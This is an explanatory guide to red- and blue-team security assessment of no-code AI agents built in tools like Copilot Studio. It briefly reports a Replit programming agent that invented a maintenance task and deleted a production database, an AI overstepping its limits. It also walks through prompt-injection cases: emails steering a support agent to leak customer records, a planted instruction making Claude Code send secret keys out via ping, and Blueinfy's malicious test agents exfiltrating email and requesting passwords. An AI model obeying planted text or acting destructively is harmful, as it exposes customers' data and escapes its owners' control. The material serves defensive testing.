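# How red teams and blue teams assess the security of no-code AI agents

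## What is a no-code AI agent, and what do red and blue teams do with one?

A no-code AI agent is a software assistant that a person builds with menus and plain-language instructions, without writing a program. It uses a language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to interpret a request, and it can then search documents, look up records or send email to carry it out. Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce, ServiceNow and n8n are all tools for building such agents. Some of these tools also accept small pieces of code, so vendors often prefer the term "low-code". According to Microsoft's *Copilot Studio overview*, customers can create agents there without data scientists or developers. The person who builds an agent, called its maker, is often an employee in finance, sales or personnel who has never released software before.

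A red team is a group of security specialists who attack a no-code agent, with permission from the organisation that uses it, to learn what a real attacker could make it do. A blue team defends the organisation's agents by keeping track of those in use, detecting attacks on them and closing security gaps. There are many agents to assess. Microsoft (2026) reported on 17 November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its console for managing them, since the console's launch in May, though that count includes agents of every kind, not only no-code ones.

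### The parts of an agent

In an invented example, a company's support desk receives more email than its staff can answer, so one employee builds an agent in Copilot Studio. The agent reads the support inbox, looks up the customer who wrote, and emails a reply. Anyone can write to that inbox. To connect the agent to the customer database, the maker signs in with their own work account, which the agent then uses for every lookup. That account can read 40,000 customer records, while an ordinary support employee's account can read 600.

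A language model called the orchestrator does the agent's planning. It receives the request and selects which of the agent's other parts to use, and in what order. One agent can run on several models. The company Pluto Security analysed Copilot Studio agents in a research tenant (an organisation's own space on a cloud platform). It found in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the default orchestrator, while GPT-4.1 mini handled prompts inside conversation flows and Claude Sonnet 4.5 operated a web browser. All three could work on a single message. This mixture affected security, because the GPT-4.1 mini step refused Pluto's hostile prompts five times out of five, but the orchestrator did not treat the refusals as a warning and went on planning with other tools. Those defaults may already be out of date, since Microsoft's *New and improved*, a product update from September 2026, lists Claude Sonnet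 5 and GPT-5.5 Chat among the models an agent's maker can now pick.

The maker writes instructions in ordinary sentences, describing what the agent is for and how it should behave. For the support desk, the maker might tell the agent to answer questions about orders and deliveries, look up the customer first and keep a friendly tone. The model usually follows these instructions, but nothing enforces them the way a program enforces a rule.

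Topics give firmer control. A topic is a conversation flow that the maker lays out in steps, with questions and conditions. For example, a customer who asks about opening hours always gets the question "which shop?" and then the right answer. Topics date from before the product used language models, when it was a chatbot builder named Power Virtual Agents. According to Microsoft's *Classic vs. new agent experience*, agents in the newer of Copilot Studio's two building environments have no topics. They rely on instructions and on skills, which are packaged instructions that several agents can share, so an assessor who looks only for topics will miss much of what steers these agents.

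A tool is an action the agent can take in another system. The support-desk agent has two, one that looks up a customer and one that sends an email. Many tools come as connectors, which are ready-made links to other products. Microsoft offers more than a thousand of them. Other tools come from MCP servers, which offer tools to agents through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Knowledge sources are the documents, websites and databases that the agent searches for answers. The support-desk agent searches the returns policy and a page on delivery times. An agent can also hand part of its work to other agents attached to it.

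Channels are the places where people reach an agent, such as Teams, WhatsApp or a public web page. A trigger starts the agent without a chat, either on a schedule or in response to an event such as an incoming email. A trigger can expose an agent to outsiders just as a public channel does. The support-desk maker may never have published the agent to a public channel, and may think of it as internal, but anyone who has the inbox's address can reach it by sending an email.

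An agent's identity is the account it uses to sign in to other systems. Since July 2026, Copilot Studio has created an entry for every new agent in Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts. The entry does not determine whose permissions a tool uses. The support-desk agent has an entry but still opens customer records as its maker. Microsoft describes this setting as the use of maker-provided credentials, and it can give an agent's users more access than they have themselves. The maker may have had little choice, because agents that start on an event could use only their maker's credentials, according to Microsoft's FAQ as of May 2026. In October, Moore (2026) announced accounts for agents that belong to the organisation and remain when any one employee leaves a job, in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*. Supported agents can now have their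 own Microsoft 365 account, so the maker's may not be the only option for long.

### One message from arrival to reply

A customer emails the support desk to ask where a parcel is. The email fires the trigger, which passes the event's details to the orchestrator. The orchestrator works from those details and the maker's instructions for both the trigger and the agent as a whole.

It then builds a plan, an ordered list of steps. It chooses the steps by comparing the request with the names, descriptions, inputs and outputs of everything the maker has connected. Microsoft advises in its orchestration guidance that names matter most, so the orchestrator is more likely to pick a tool named "TranslateText" for a translation than one named "Flow1". For the parcel question, the plan might be to look up the customer by the sender's address, search the delivery page, and send an answer.

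The platform now carries out the steps. The lookup tool signs in to the customer database as the maker and returns the record. The knowledge search returns a passage on delivery times. If a tool needs information the orchestrator doesn't have, such as an order number, the orchestrator can prompt the user for it. In a chat, it also uses the last ten turns of the conversation to fill such gaps. The model then writes a reply from the results, and the email tool sends it. Copilot Studio saves the steps in a transcript, along with the orchestrator's stated reason for choosing them.

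No employee took part in this. Microsoft recommends that makers sort an agent's actions by risk into those the agent may take alone, those the user must confirm in the conversation, and those a manager or administrator must approve outside it. The support-desk maker has set up no such checks, and user confirmation would give little protection here anyway, because the user is whoever wrote the email.

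How persistently an agent pursues its plan depends on its harness, the software that connects the model to the agent's other parts. Copilot Studio has two, a standard one and a newer one that Microsoft (2026) renamed the Microsoft Copilot harness on 28 October. In Microsoft's internal evaluations, agents on the newer harness kept trying after a failed tool call in 84 to 91 per cent of cases, compared with fewer than 7 per cent on the standard one. These evaluations covered ordinary tasks, not attacks, but an attack that stalls at its first error on the standard harness might get further on the newer one, so a red team should record which harness it tested.

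The choice used to be final. A preview feature now moves an agent across, but it does so by building a second agent beside the first (Gomez, 2026, *Copilot Studio*). The copy gets the instructions and tools but not the knowledge sources, and the original keeps running, so a test of the original doesn't cover the copy.

### Settings in place of code

A developer who writes an agent as a program usually keeps it in a repository, which records every change and who made it. In a careful team, a colleague reads each change before it goes live. A maker in Copilot Studio fills in fields on a web page and presses a button to publish. *Inside Copilot Studio*, by the security company BeyondTrust, describes how the instructions, topics and list of tools are then stored as records in Dataverse, the Microsoft database behind the product. There may be no repository and no second reader. This is more a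 habit than a technical necessity, because Microsoft also offers a plugin that lets coding assistants edit an agent's parts as text files. A team using it could review changes as developers do, but few support-desk employees will work that way.

An assessor can't get source code for the support-desk agent, because the only code behind it is Microsoft's. But a few short records in the agent's settings show which inbox starts it, which tools it has and which account each tool uses. In a program, that information might be spread over many files.

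The vendor and the customer also divide responsibility for the agent. The vendor runs the software. According to Microsoft's guidance on agent identities, Copilot Studio manages an agent's code, credentials and deployment, whereas the developers of a custom-built agent own the code themselves. The customer controls the settings and, under the terms, is "solely responsible for the design, development, and implementation" of the agent. If the support-desk agent emails someone's address to a stranger, Microsoft's position will be that the customer chose the open inbox and the maker's account.

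Several departments share the customer's half. Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* (November 2026) gives the administrator of the Power Platform, the product family that includes Copilot Studio, the job of deciding where people may build and which connectors they may use. Identity administrators manage accounts and permissions, and compliance and data security staff look after the information that agents handle. None of these people built the support-desk agent, and its maker may not know about them.

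Pluto's tests show why a team should ask who can fix each weakness. Pluto tried more than twenty known tricks for making an agent's web requests reach private network addresses, and Microsoft's checks, which customers get for free, blocked every one. Pluto also found that Copilot Studio turns web addresses from outside material into clickable links in the agent's replies, and neither makers nor administrators can turn this off. A customer can only report the problem and work around it. Sometimes a third party controls part of the system. The operator of an MCP server writes its tool descriptions, and Pluto saw Copilot Studio fetch them again for each new chat session. The operator can therefore change a description after the maker has approved it, and the maker gets no notice.

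### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives both the maker's instructions and the material the agent handles as language, and nothing reliably separates what it should obey from what it should only read.

In a direct injection, the attacker types the text to the agent. For example, a visitor to a shop's chatbot might tell it to forget about shoes and discuss only tulips. In an indirect injection, the text is inside content that the agent reads while doing something else. Suppose the owner of a recipe website adds a line to a soup recipe asking any AI assistant that summarises the page to end with the name of a flower. When a reader asks an assistant for a summary, the summary ends with "tulip", although the reader typed nothing unusual and the website's owner never had access to the assistant.

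The same mechanism does harm once the agent has tools. Microsoft's Defender researchers compare an agent's tools to the ability to run code, because someone who can influence the agent's plan can trigger anything the agent can do without breaking into any system. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, similar to the support desk, a finance agent processes every message sent to an invoice mailbox. An outsider sends what looks like an invoice but contains hidden instructions to search the agent's knowledge for unrelated confidential information and email it back. BeyondTrust describes a real case, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot nicknamed EchoLeak, through which an email could cause the assistant to leak private data to an attacker.

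An injection in an email to the support desk is hard to classify as direct or indirect, because the sender is both the agent's user and the author of the content it reads. By the definition above it is indirect, since it arrives as an email to process and not as a turn in a chat. The label matters less to the company than the fact that the agent reads text from strangers, has access to 40,000 customer records and can send email out.

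Microsoft states that Copilot Studio inspects user messages, trigger data, tool results and knowledge content for malicious instructions and blocks what it detects. In Pluto's tests, the defences reliably caught text that looked like a command but missed the same intent written as an ordinary product description. A team therefore has to test a particular agent to find out whether it resists such instructions.

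### What each team does

To test the support desk agent, the red team emails its inbox from an outside address, as any stranger could. To avoid targeting real customers, the team puts a canary, a harmless and unique marker, in a made-up customer record. It then checks whether an email from someone with no right to that record can get the agent to include the marker in a reply. If the company allows it, the red team reads the agent's settings before testing to reduce guesswork.

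The blue team needs to know that the agent exists, who made it and what it can reach. It monitors the transcripts, looks for replies that contain another customer's data, and cuts off the agent if necessary. It usually needs the maker's help with repairs, since it may not know why the agent has its tools. Some organisations give repairs to a separate group. Microsoft's security product Perception divides the work this way among AI agents. Red agents simulate attacks, blue agents detect them and green agents fix the problems found, according to El Destape's *Chau a las tareas repetitivas* (2026), an Argentine news report.

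A red team can work in secret, which shows whether the defenders notice an attack they are not expecting. In a joint exercise, which security staff often call a purple team exercise, the red team announces each attempt and the blue team checks what its logs and alerts picked up. If the canary leaves in a reply and no alert goes off, both teams learn it at the same time. Once the maker has changed the settings, the red team can send the same email again.

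## What should an assessment cover, and who must agree to it?

An assessment should cover the agent's settings, the behaviour of its language model and the platform's own software, because different people fix each of them. When a canary turns up in an email to the wrong person, the red team has shown that the support-desk agent leaks, but the cause may lie in any of the three.

### Three layers that can fail

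The settings are everything the customer chose, such as the inbox, the tools, the instructions and the account behind each tool. The support-desk lookup runs under the maker's account, which is a weakness in this layer. The maker can change the account, and an administrator can block a connector for everyone. Microsoft has published a list of ten common mistakes in such settings.

The model's behaviour is harder to repair. If the model treats a line in a customer's email as a command, the maker can reword the agent's instructions or pick another model, Microsoft can add filters, and the model's developer can train it to resist. These changes make the attack less likely to work, but they cannot guarantee that the model will ignore the next planted command.

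The vendor's platform software runs every customer's agents. A bug in it could expose data even if an agent's maker had chosen every setting well. Only the vendor can fix the bug, but the customer can report it and switch off the affected feature in the meantime.

Real attacks often exploit more than one layer of a system. Researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities analysed eleven of them in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). In one, the target was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out. Anthropic had exempted ping, a command that checks whether another computer responds. An instruction planted in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and send them out in the address lookup that ping performs. The model obeyed text it should only have read, and the exemption let the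 data leave. Anthropic could fix the exemption list with certainty, but no company can yet guarantee that a model will ignore planted instructions. The researchers therefore recommend treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing limits outside it. They found that information could flow where it should not in all eleven attacks, and that excessive access contributed to six.

A small experiment by a Microsoft employee points to the same conclusion. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) gave an agent running on GPT-5.1 five tools and tested it ten times in each of four risky situations. It behaved unsafely in 40 to 100 per cent of the runs, depending on the situation. Light restrictions, such as a shorter list of permitted tools, substantially reduced unsafe behaviour with the same model. The percentages won't carry over, because there were only ten runs per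 situation and the tasks resembled a programmer's work more than a support desk's. It is probably still worth trying to fix the settings before hoping for a better model.

### Which agents to test first

A company with hundreds of agents can't test them all in depth. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), can help it choose which to test that way. It describes an agent as dangerous when it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. One indirect injection may then be enough to steal the data. If any one of the three is missing, this particular theft fails.

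The support-desk agent has all three, in its customer lookup, its open inbox and its email tool. Two other invented agents each lack at least one. The first answers employees' questions about holiday rules from the staff handbook and can't send anything outside the company. The second reads public news sites and emails a digest to subscribers, so it reads untrusted text and sends mail, but it holds nothing private. A planted instruction could still put embarrassing text in the digest. Neither agent needs testing before the support-desk agent.

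Willison wrote this as a warning to people who combine tools, so a team that uses it to rank agents has to decide what counts as a way for data to get out and how to treat connected agents. He counts even a link that a user might click, because the link's address can carry stolen data. The clickable links that Pluto found in Copilot Studio's replies therefore count, even for an agent with no email tool. An agent that answers strangers on a public web page also has a way out, since its replies go to them. If one agent reads outside email and hands work to another that holds customer data, the team should count the ingredients across both. Among agents with all three, it makes sense to start with those that reach the most sensitive data and run without any human check.

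The trifecta also suggests repairs. The company could limit the lookup tool to the record that matches the sender's address, and have the database, not the model, enforce that limit. This would remove the agent's access to most of the private data, provided the mail system checks that the address is genuine. The support desk can't close its inbox, and allowing the agent to reply only to the sender would not help, because the sender may be the attacker.

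In June 2025 Willison was "deeply suspicious" of filters advertised as catching 95 per cent of attacks, since an attacker can keep rephrasing until something gets through. The 2026 study of eleven attacks reached much the same conclusion about defences built on models. Vendors do repair the individual cases that researchers report, usually by closing the route by which data leaves. Willison argues that they can't do this for combinations that customers assemble themselves, and makers routinely assemble such combinations.

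### What the OWASP list adds

The trifecta covers data theft, but not an agent that deletes records, pays a false invoice or misleads an employee. For wider coverage, many teams use the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) published on 9 December. OWASP is a non-profit whose lists of common weaknesses have long been a baseline in web security. The table simplifies the definitions of the ten categories in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* and applies each category to the support desk.

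| Category | What goes wrong | What it could mean at the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack (ASI01) | Planted text redirects the agent's plan | A customer's email contains hidden instructions |
| Tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02) | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | The email tool sends one customer's address to another |
| Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) | The agent acts with more access than it should | A stranger's question runs on the maker's account |
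| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) | An attacker tampers with an outside component | The operator of an added MCP server changes a tool's description |
| Unexpected code execution (ASI05) | The agent runs code that an attacker influenced | Relevant only if the maker adds a tool that runs code |
| Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) | False material stays in what the agent reads later | Someone alters the page on delivery times |
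| Insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07) | An attacker fakes or changes messages between agents | Relevant only if the maker connects another agent |
| Cascading failures (ASI08) | One fault spreads through linked systems | A customer's own agent answers each reply, and the two keep emailing |
| Human–agent trust exploitation (ASI09) | People trust a confident but false answer | A customer follows a fraudulent link in an official reply |
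| Rogue agents (ASI10) | The agent acts outside its purpose | The agent starts emailing people who never wrote in |

The list makes a team think about cases it might otherwise skip. Its co-lead, Sotiropoulos (2026), illustrates the last category in *Agentic Security* with a programming agent at the company Replit. The agent invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted a production database. According to this account, no attacker was needed, so a team that tested only for planted instructions would have missed the danger.

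The categories often overlap. If a planted email makes the support-desk agent send out another customer's record, the leak is a goal hijack, a tool misuse and an identity problem at once. Sotiropoulos's own example of tool misuse begins with an attacker's crafted input, so it could equally illustrate goal hijack. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of documented failures, assigns OWASP categories to 451 incidents and gives 350 of them more than one, with an average of 2.14. A report that counts findings by category can therefore count one leak three times. The registry records one dominant category for each incident and lists the others after it, and a red team can do the same. The team should also note the layer, since a code such as "ASI01" doesn't identify whom to contact.

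The list is also incomplete. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) reports a comparison of sixteen security frameworks against 193 threats to AI agents. Guidance from OWASP's agentic security project came first, with at least moderate advice on 65.3 per cent of the threats, but it offered direct and specific remedies for only 14.5 per cent. In its *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), Cisco recommends the OWASP lists for planning red-team exercises but criticises their lack of detail on how attacks look in practice, so a team still has to write its own tests.

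Microsoft matches the categories to safeguards in Copilot Studio, and those matches deserve testing too. For rogue agents, for example, Microsoft points out that an agent can't change its own logic or add tools until someone republishes it. But that safeguard covers only the maker's part of the agent, and Pluto found that an outside operator can change the MCP tool descriptions.

### Written permission and the vendor's rules

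The company that owns the agent must agree to the test in writing. Microsoft requires outside testers to get explicit written authorisation from the owner of what they test, and to include it in the service agreement before they start. It won't grant this authorisation on a customer's behalf. For the support desk agent, the maker's approval isn't enough, because the test also touches a shared inbox, a customer database and a colleague's account. The head of support, the database's owner, the administrators and the staff responsible for privacy also need to agree. If another firm runs the database or an MCP server, that firm needs to agree too. The written agreement should name the agent, the accounts and addresses the testers will use, the dates, the forbidden actions and the people to call.

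Permission from the customer doesn't override the vendor's terms. Microsoft has one set of rules for testing its online products, which covers its AI services and applies equally to customers and the testers they hire. It encourages testers to create trial tenants and to try to get past the restrictions in an agent's instructions, as long as they stay within their own tenant or have explicit permission for someone else's. Microsoft prohibits, among other things, the following:

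- opening other people's data without permission
- using passwords or keys that belong to someone else, even leaked ones
- attempts to overload a service, and automated tests that cause excessive traffic
- using Microsoft's services for phishing, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or other information

How far the red team can pursue a weakness depends on which of the three layers it is in. If the team finds that the maker's account exposes too many records, it can pursue the weakness as far as the company has agreed. If it finds a flaw in Copilot Studio itself, Microsoft's rules forbid using that flaw to explore further, so the team must stop once it has proved the flaw exists and report it to Microsoft's Security Response Center.

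Microsoft's general rules include no approval step for tests in a team's own tenant. Azure, Microsoft's general cloud service, has not required advance approval since June 2017, but Microsoft says this change applies to no other cloud product. Copilot Studio belongs to the Power Platform, so the Azure change doesn't settle whether testing it needs approval. A cautious team can ask Microsoft and keep the answer. It should also save a dated copy of the rules, because they change. An earlier version of Microsoft's *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement* listed the Power Platform and Copilot by name, while the current one covers them through a general description. Even a permitted test may set off Microsoft's automatic defences, and Microsoft reserves the right to interrupt any attack, including a valid test. A team that has its authorisation at hand can clear up the confusion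 faster.

Salesforce's written rules are stricter. Salesforce (2025), the 8 July version of its acceptable use policy, forbids "significant load or security testing" without the company's written consent, but doesn't define "significant". Salesforce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which is for researchers who report flaws, requires testers to use test accounts in a trial or Developer Edition, a standalone copy of the product for building and testing. According to MuleSoft's *Run Vulnerability Assessment and Penetration Tests*, customers of Salesforce's MuleSoft integration product may start testing without notice, but only under a separate Security Assessment Agreement, and they may attack only the servers that run their own applications. These differences are a good reason to get written consent before testing an agent built in Salesforce's Agentforce.

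### Making the test safe

Testing a copy of the agent protects customers, but differences between the copy and the original can hide flaws. If a tester connects the copy's lookup tool with a test account instead of the maker's, the copy loses the maker's excessive access and the tester misses that flaw. The copy needs the same instructions, model, harness, tools and administrator's policies as the live agent, and an account with access as broad as the maker's, but to a database of invented customers. The team can attack the copy, then send a few harmless emails to the live agent to check that it behaves the same way.

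Each invented record carries its own canary, a marker that shows which record leaked. For outgoing mail, the team uses a mail sink, a test mailbox or server that accepts every message and passes none on. Without one, a successful attack on the copy could send a bizarre email to a real person, and could break Microsoft's rule on phishing if the message tried to trick them.

Some actions can't be undone, such as emailing a stranger, making a payment or, often, deleting a record. The team should list every such action the agent can take and either disconnect it or replace it with a harmless stand-in that records the request. It should also agree on a maximum number of test messages, partly because Microsoft limits traffic.

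A stop procedure lists the events that end the test and the person who can switch the agent off. Those events should include real customer data appearing in a reply and mail going outside the sink. The team should try the switch before the test starts, in case only the agent's maker can disable it and the maker is away. If testers reach data in Microsoft's services that they had no right to see, Microsoft requires them to stop at once, notify its security centre, delete the data and mention the event in their report. If the data belongs to the company's own customers, the privacy staff must also decide whether the law requires a breach report.

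Whether to tell the blue team about a test depends on what the company wants to learn. Microsoft's *Explore attack simulation and penetration testing* describes a permanent red team for Microsoft 365 that tries to avoid detection, so that the company can measure how quickly its defenders notice and remove an intruder. This approach is worth copying once a company has alerts for its agents. Before then, a secret test would mostly confirm that the alerts are missing, so it is more useful to announce the test and let it help the blue team write them. Even in a secret test, someone senior on the defending side should know, so that the company doesn't mistake the test for a real attack and shut down its support desk.

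### How much the testers should know

Testers with no inside knowledge can only send emails to the support address and read the replies, as any stranger could. A leak found this way is convincing because any outsider could repeat it. Finding no leak is hard to interpret, because the model may have ignored the planted text, a filter may have removed it, or the agent may have had no tool that could do the harm. The testers may also spend days guessing what the agent is connected to.

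Testing from an ordinary employee's account can show whether the agent gives staff access to more than they can already open. For example, a support employee who can open 600 customer records might ask the agent about a customer whose record isn't among them. The employee sees the agent's replies but usually few of its settings.

With full access to the settings, the testers can see that the lookup runs on the maker's account before they send any emails, and they can design their tests around that. When an attack fails, they can often tell which layer stopped it. But they may report everything the settings would allow as though an attacker could reach it. For a first assessment, the best use of limited time seems to be giving the testers full access and then having them attack from outside, because the attack shows which of the weaknesses they found in the settings an outsider can exploit.

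### The Blueinfy assessment

The security firm Blueinfy tested from another position, that of an employee who is allowed to build agents. Blueinfy's *[Case Study] Threat Simulation of AI Agents in Microsoft Copilot Studio*, published in April 2026, describes a time-limited review for a client it calls ACME. The client supplied environments with its usual policies in force. Blueinfy first reviewed the settings, including connector restrictions, access to data, protections against hostile prompts, and logging. It then built its own agents, using only the connectors and policies the client had approved, and this did not disrupt the agents in daily use. Some were ordinary agents that the testers tried to manipulate through their inputs. Others were deliberately malicious, with instructions to steal data or ask users for their passwords. A team that repeats the password scenario should aim it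 at its own test accounts, because Microsoft bans phishing.

Blueinfy's malicious agents sent users' emails, with attachments, and employees' feedback forms to its own servers outside the company. The users had no way to notice, because people who use a published agent see little of how its maker configured it. Harmless agents were also vulnerable. Instructions in an incoming message or a submitted form could make an agent that summarised a user's email send the summary to an outside server. The testers also reached MCP tools that required no sign-in and gave full access to the client's contract finances. This failure did not depend on a model's judgement, and requiring sign-in would have prevented it.

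The case shows that approved connectors are enough to steal data, at least under this client's policies. It can't show how often the attacks work, because Blueinfy doesn't give the number of agents, attempts or successes. It is also unclear whether the testers attacked any of the client's existing agents. The summary mentions passing instructions to legitimate agents, but according to the description of the method, Blueinfy built new agents instead of testing existing ones.

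For companies with too many agents to review one by one, Blueinfy proposes sorting them automatically into three tiers. High-risk agents are misconfigured or malicious, such as those that can send data to outside addresses. Medium-risk agents handle sensitive data or users' input through connectors, MCP servers or other agents. Low-risk agents only read sources such as web searches, uploaded files, SharePoint sites (where many companies keep their documents) or Dataverse. People then review the upper two tiers in depth, with attack scenarios for each agent, and approve the low tier quickly.

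The scheme saves work, but the tier boundaries need care. Often only a review shows that an agent is misconfigured, so an automatic sort has to use visible facts instead, such as whether the agent has a tool that sends email outside the company. That would put the support-desk agent in the high tier. The low tier is more worrying, because a read-only agent that searches a confidential SharePoint site and answers visitors on a public web page can reveal the site's contents in its replies, even without a sending tool. Checking every low-tier agent for Willison's three ingredients would catch this, as long as a reply to a stranger counts as a way to send data out.

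## How do teams find the agents in an organisation?

A company needs a list of its agents before it can sort them into tiers, as Blueinfy proposes. A maker can build an agent without telling the security staff, so both teams begin by searching the internet for agents that strangers can open and reading the lists that Microsoft keeps inside the organisation's tenant. Each list leaves out some kinds of agent, so a careful team compares at least two.

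### Searching from the internet

Copilot Studio can publish an agent to a demo website, a ready-made page where the maker's colleagues can try it. If the agent doesn't require sign-in, anyone with the link can use it. Shodan and Censys, search engines for internet-connected computers and web pages, can also index the page. In 2026 Pluto Security searched for pages containing a web address used by Copilot Studio and within seconds found three agents in production use.

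An anonymous visitor to such a page can do almost anything a signed-in user can. The one exception Pluto found was the tool that operates a web browser, which Microsoft blocks on agents that don't require sign-in. If the support-desk maker had opened a demo page to show a manager and then forgotten it, a stranger could look up customers by chatting with the agent. Pluto advises makers to turn sign-in back on and republish the agent after every demonstration.

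Anyone can run this search, so it shows the company what an outsider can find. It finds only agents with a public page that a search engine has already visited. The support-desk agent would not turn up, even though any stranger can reach it by email. The red team also has to confirm that a page belongs to its client before typing anything into it, because it has permission to test only that client's agents.

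CopilotHunter, an older tool, found agents without using search engines. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, released it at the Black Hat conference in August 2024 as part of a toolset named *Power Pwn*. It could scan one tenant or the whole internet, according to Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for 15 Ways to Break Your Copilot* (2024), and it needed no password. Zenity's *Assess your risk from AI apps, copilots, agents, and bots* explains that the tool tried combinations of the values in agents' web addresses until a response from Microsoft's service revealed that an agent existed. Dark Reading's *Creating Insecure AI Assistants With Microsoft Copilot Studio Is Easy* reports Bargury's complaint that agents made with Copilot Studio were not secure by default.

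Microsoft has since begun letting administrators require its own sign-in for the agents in an environment, a separately governed compartment of the tenant. itelio's published copy of Microsoft's notice gives 2 September 2026 as the date of general release. Where no administrator has turned this on, a maker can still leave an agent open. *Power Pwn* still lists the scanner among its features, but the scanner guesses addresses and so depends on how Microsoft forms them. An empty result from a 2024 scanner is therefore weak evidence that no agent is open. Opening each known demo page in a signed-out browser is a safer check.

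### Lists inside the tenant

An ordinary work account is enough to list many of a company's agents. Pluto found that a user without an administrator role can retrieve the accounts that Entra classifies as agent identities with one request to Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to read Microsoft 365 data. According to Microsoft, each record includes the agent's name, ID, creation date and tags, and whether it is enabled. An attacker who has stolen an employee's password can run the same query.

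Guests may be able to run the query too. Microsoft's *Analyze Azure role permissions* lists reading the properties of enterprise applications, which include agent identities, among a guest's default permissions. The red team should try the query from a guest account. A company can hide Entra's administration website from ordinary staff, but the query doesn't go through that website, and Microsoft warns that the setting "is NOT a security measure".

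Pluto says an employee can also learn an agent's connector permissions this way, but these show only part of what the agent can reach. According to Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*, Copilot Studio adds the permissions when the maker publishes the agent, and only for Microsoft's own and certified connectors. It adds none for custom connectors or MCP servers. An agent that reads contract finances through an MCP server, like the one Blueinfy reached, could therefore look harmless in the directory.

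The Entra administration website has a searchable list of agent identities, with links to each agent's logs, owners and sponsor (the person accountable for it). Microsoft says any Entra user can view the list, but Topedia's *Agent Registry is moving from Microsoft Entra to Agent 365* (2026) states that seeing every agent on it requires the Agent ID Administrator role. A team can check this by comparing what the page shows to an ordinary account and to an administrator's. The list leaves out agents that have no Entra identity. Some of those appear in a separate registry, which Microsoft has moved to Agent 365, and Topedia says that seeing every agent there requires the AI Administrator role.

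Microsoft's *Power Platform inventory* describes what is probably the fullest list of agents built in Copilot Studio. Only a Power Platform administrator or a Dynamics 365 administrator can open the list. It covers both drafts and published agents, and changes appear within 15 minutes. It also covers agents from Agent Builder, a simpler tool inside Microsoft 365 Copilot. It shows each agent's owner, environment, channels, sign-in mode and date of last publication. The support-desk agent would appear in it. An administrator can also pick out agents that require no sign-in, including any that the internet search missed.

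The inventory's search box covers only the entries loaded on the screen, at most 1,000, so a large company should filter or export the list. The inventory leaves out changes the maker hasn't published yet and agents built outside the Power Platform. The Microsoft 365 admin center covers more of those outside agents and includes agents from Microsoft and other vendors, but it leaves out drafts. The two pages can therefore give quite different counts even when both are correct.

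Security staff can use the inventory in Microsoft's security product, Defender. It covers agents from Copilot Studio, Microsoft's developer platform Foundry and some other companies' clouds, as well as agents that Defender discovers on employees' computers. Microsoft describes a table, AgentsInfo, that holds each agent's tools, knowledge sources and sign-in settings. The table stores repeated snapshots, which can help show when an agent appeared or changed, but a query that doesn't filter out the repeats counts the same agent several times.

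Defender's table includes cloud agents only if they are registered with Agent 365, and since 1 July 2026 the inventory has required an Agent 365 licence. According to Microsoft, tenants without one see licensing guidance instead of the inventory. Miller (2026), in *AI Features Cut from Defender for Cloud to Enhance Agent 365*, confirmed on 6 July that the change had taken effect and noted that it raised customers' costs. Microsoft offers a 30-day trial with 25 seats, which might be enough for a single assessment.

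### Older agents and other gaps

The directory query looks for agent identities, so it misses older Copilot Studio agents, although Pluto wrote that it returns every published one. Copilot Studio began to create agent identities automatically on 18 March 2026, although organisations could opt out. Before that, it registered each agent as an application, and Microsoft says Entra treats these older agents as standard applications. A second query can find them by their tags, the most reliable of which names Copilot Studio as the creator.

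| Kind of agent | Directory query for agent identities | Entra agent list | Power Platform inventory | Defender inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio agent with an agent identity | Yes | Yes | Yes | If registered with Agent 365 |
| Older Copilot Studio agent | No | Yes, marked as not using an agent identity | Yes | If registered with Agent 365 |
| Agent Builder agent | No | No | Yes | If registered with Agent 365 |
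| Connected subagent | No | No | Probably not separately | Probably not separately |

The table follows Microsoft's documentation, except for the last row, which rests mostly on tests by Pluto Security. Pluto found that Copilot Studio stores a connected subagent (an agent attached to another agent) as part of its parent, with no identity of its own. An administrator can list subagents by querying Dataverse, but a maker with the default role can read only the subagents they added, so the parent agent's owner may be unable to read one that a colleague attached. Chatbots from the first version of Power Virtual Agents are also easy to overlook, because the Power Platform inventory omits them and Microsoft lists them on a separate page.

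The row for older agents is likely to go out of date. Microsoft started a self-service migration to agent identities on 24 August 2026 and automatic migration in September, according to Entradiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, which tracks changes to the product. An agent that the directory query missed in August may therefore appear in December even though it isn't new. Before reporting a surge in new agents, the blue team should check their creation dates in the Power Platform inventory.

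### What an agent's name reveals

Anyone who can query the directory can see from a name such as "Payroll-Assistant-Production" what the agent does and that it is in live use. Some names also reveal a developer's identity or the company's naming system. An attacker with one stolen account would probably try the payroll agent before one that books meeting rooms. Pluto therefore recommends neutral names, such as the word "agent" followed by a short code.

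Giving an agent a meaningless name offers modest protection, because the Entra list also shows its description, owners and permissions. If the owner is a payroll manager, the agent's purpose is still easy to guess. The maker would also have to make the description vague, and the orchestrator might then hand work to the wrong connected agent.

Neutral names also make the defenders' work harder. An analyst who gets an alert about "Agent 7A3F" at night has to find out what it does and whom to call before deciding whether to switch it off. Renaming can make records inconsistent, too. *Gaps, Limitations & Roadmap* (2026), an independent site updated in March, reported that agents renamed in Copilot Studio kept their original names in Entra. If this is still the case, renaming an agent may confuse the blue team and leave the revealing name in the directory.

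A company that gives its agents neutral names needs a private register that links each agent's ID to its purpose, owner and emergency contact. The ID matters more than the name because the Power Platform inventory lists each agent's Dataverse ID and Entra ID, so the team can match entries across different records. If nobody will keep the register up to date, plain names are probably safer, though the company might still use neutral names for the few agents whose purpose would attract an attacker.

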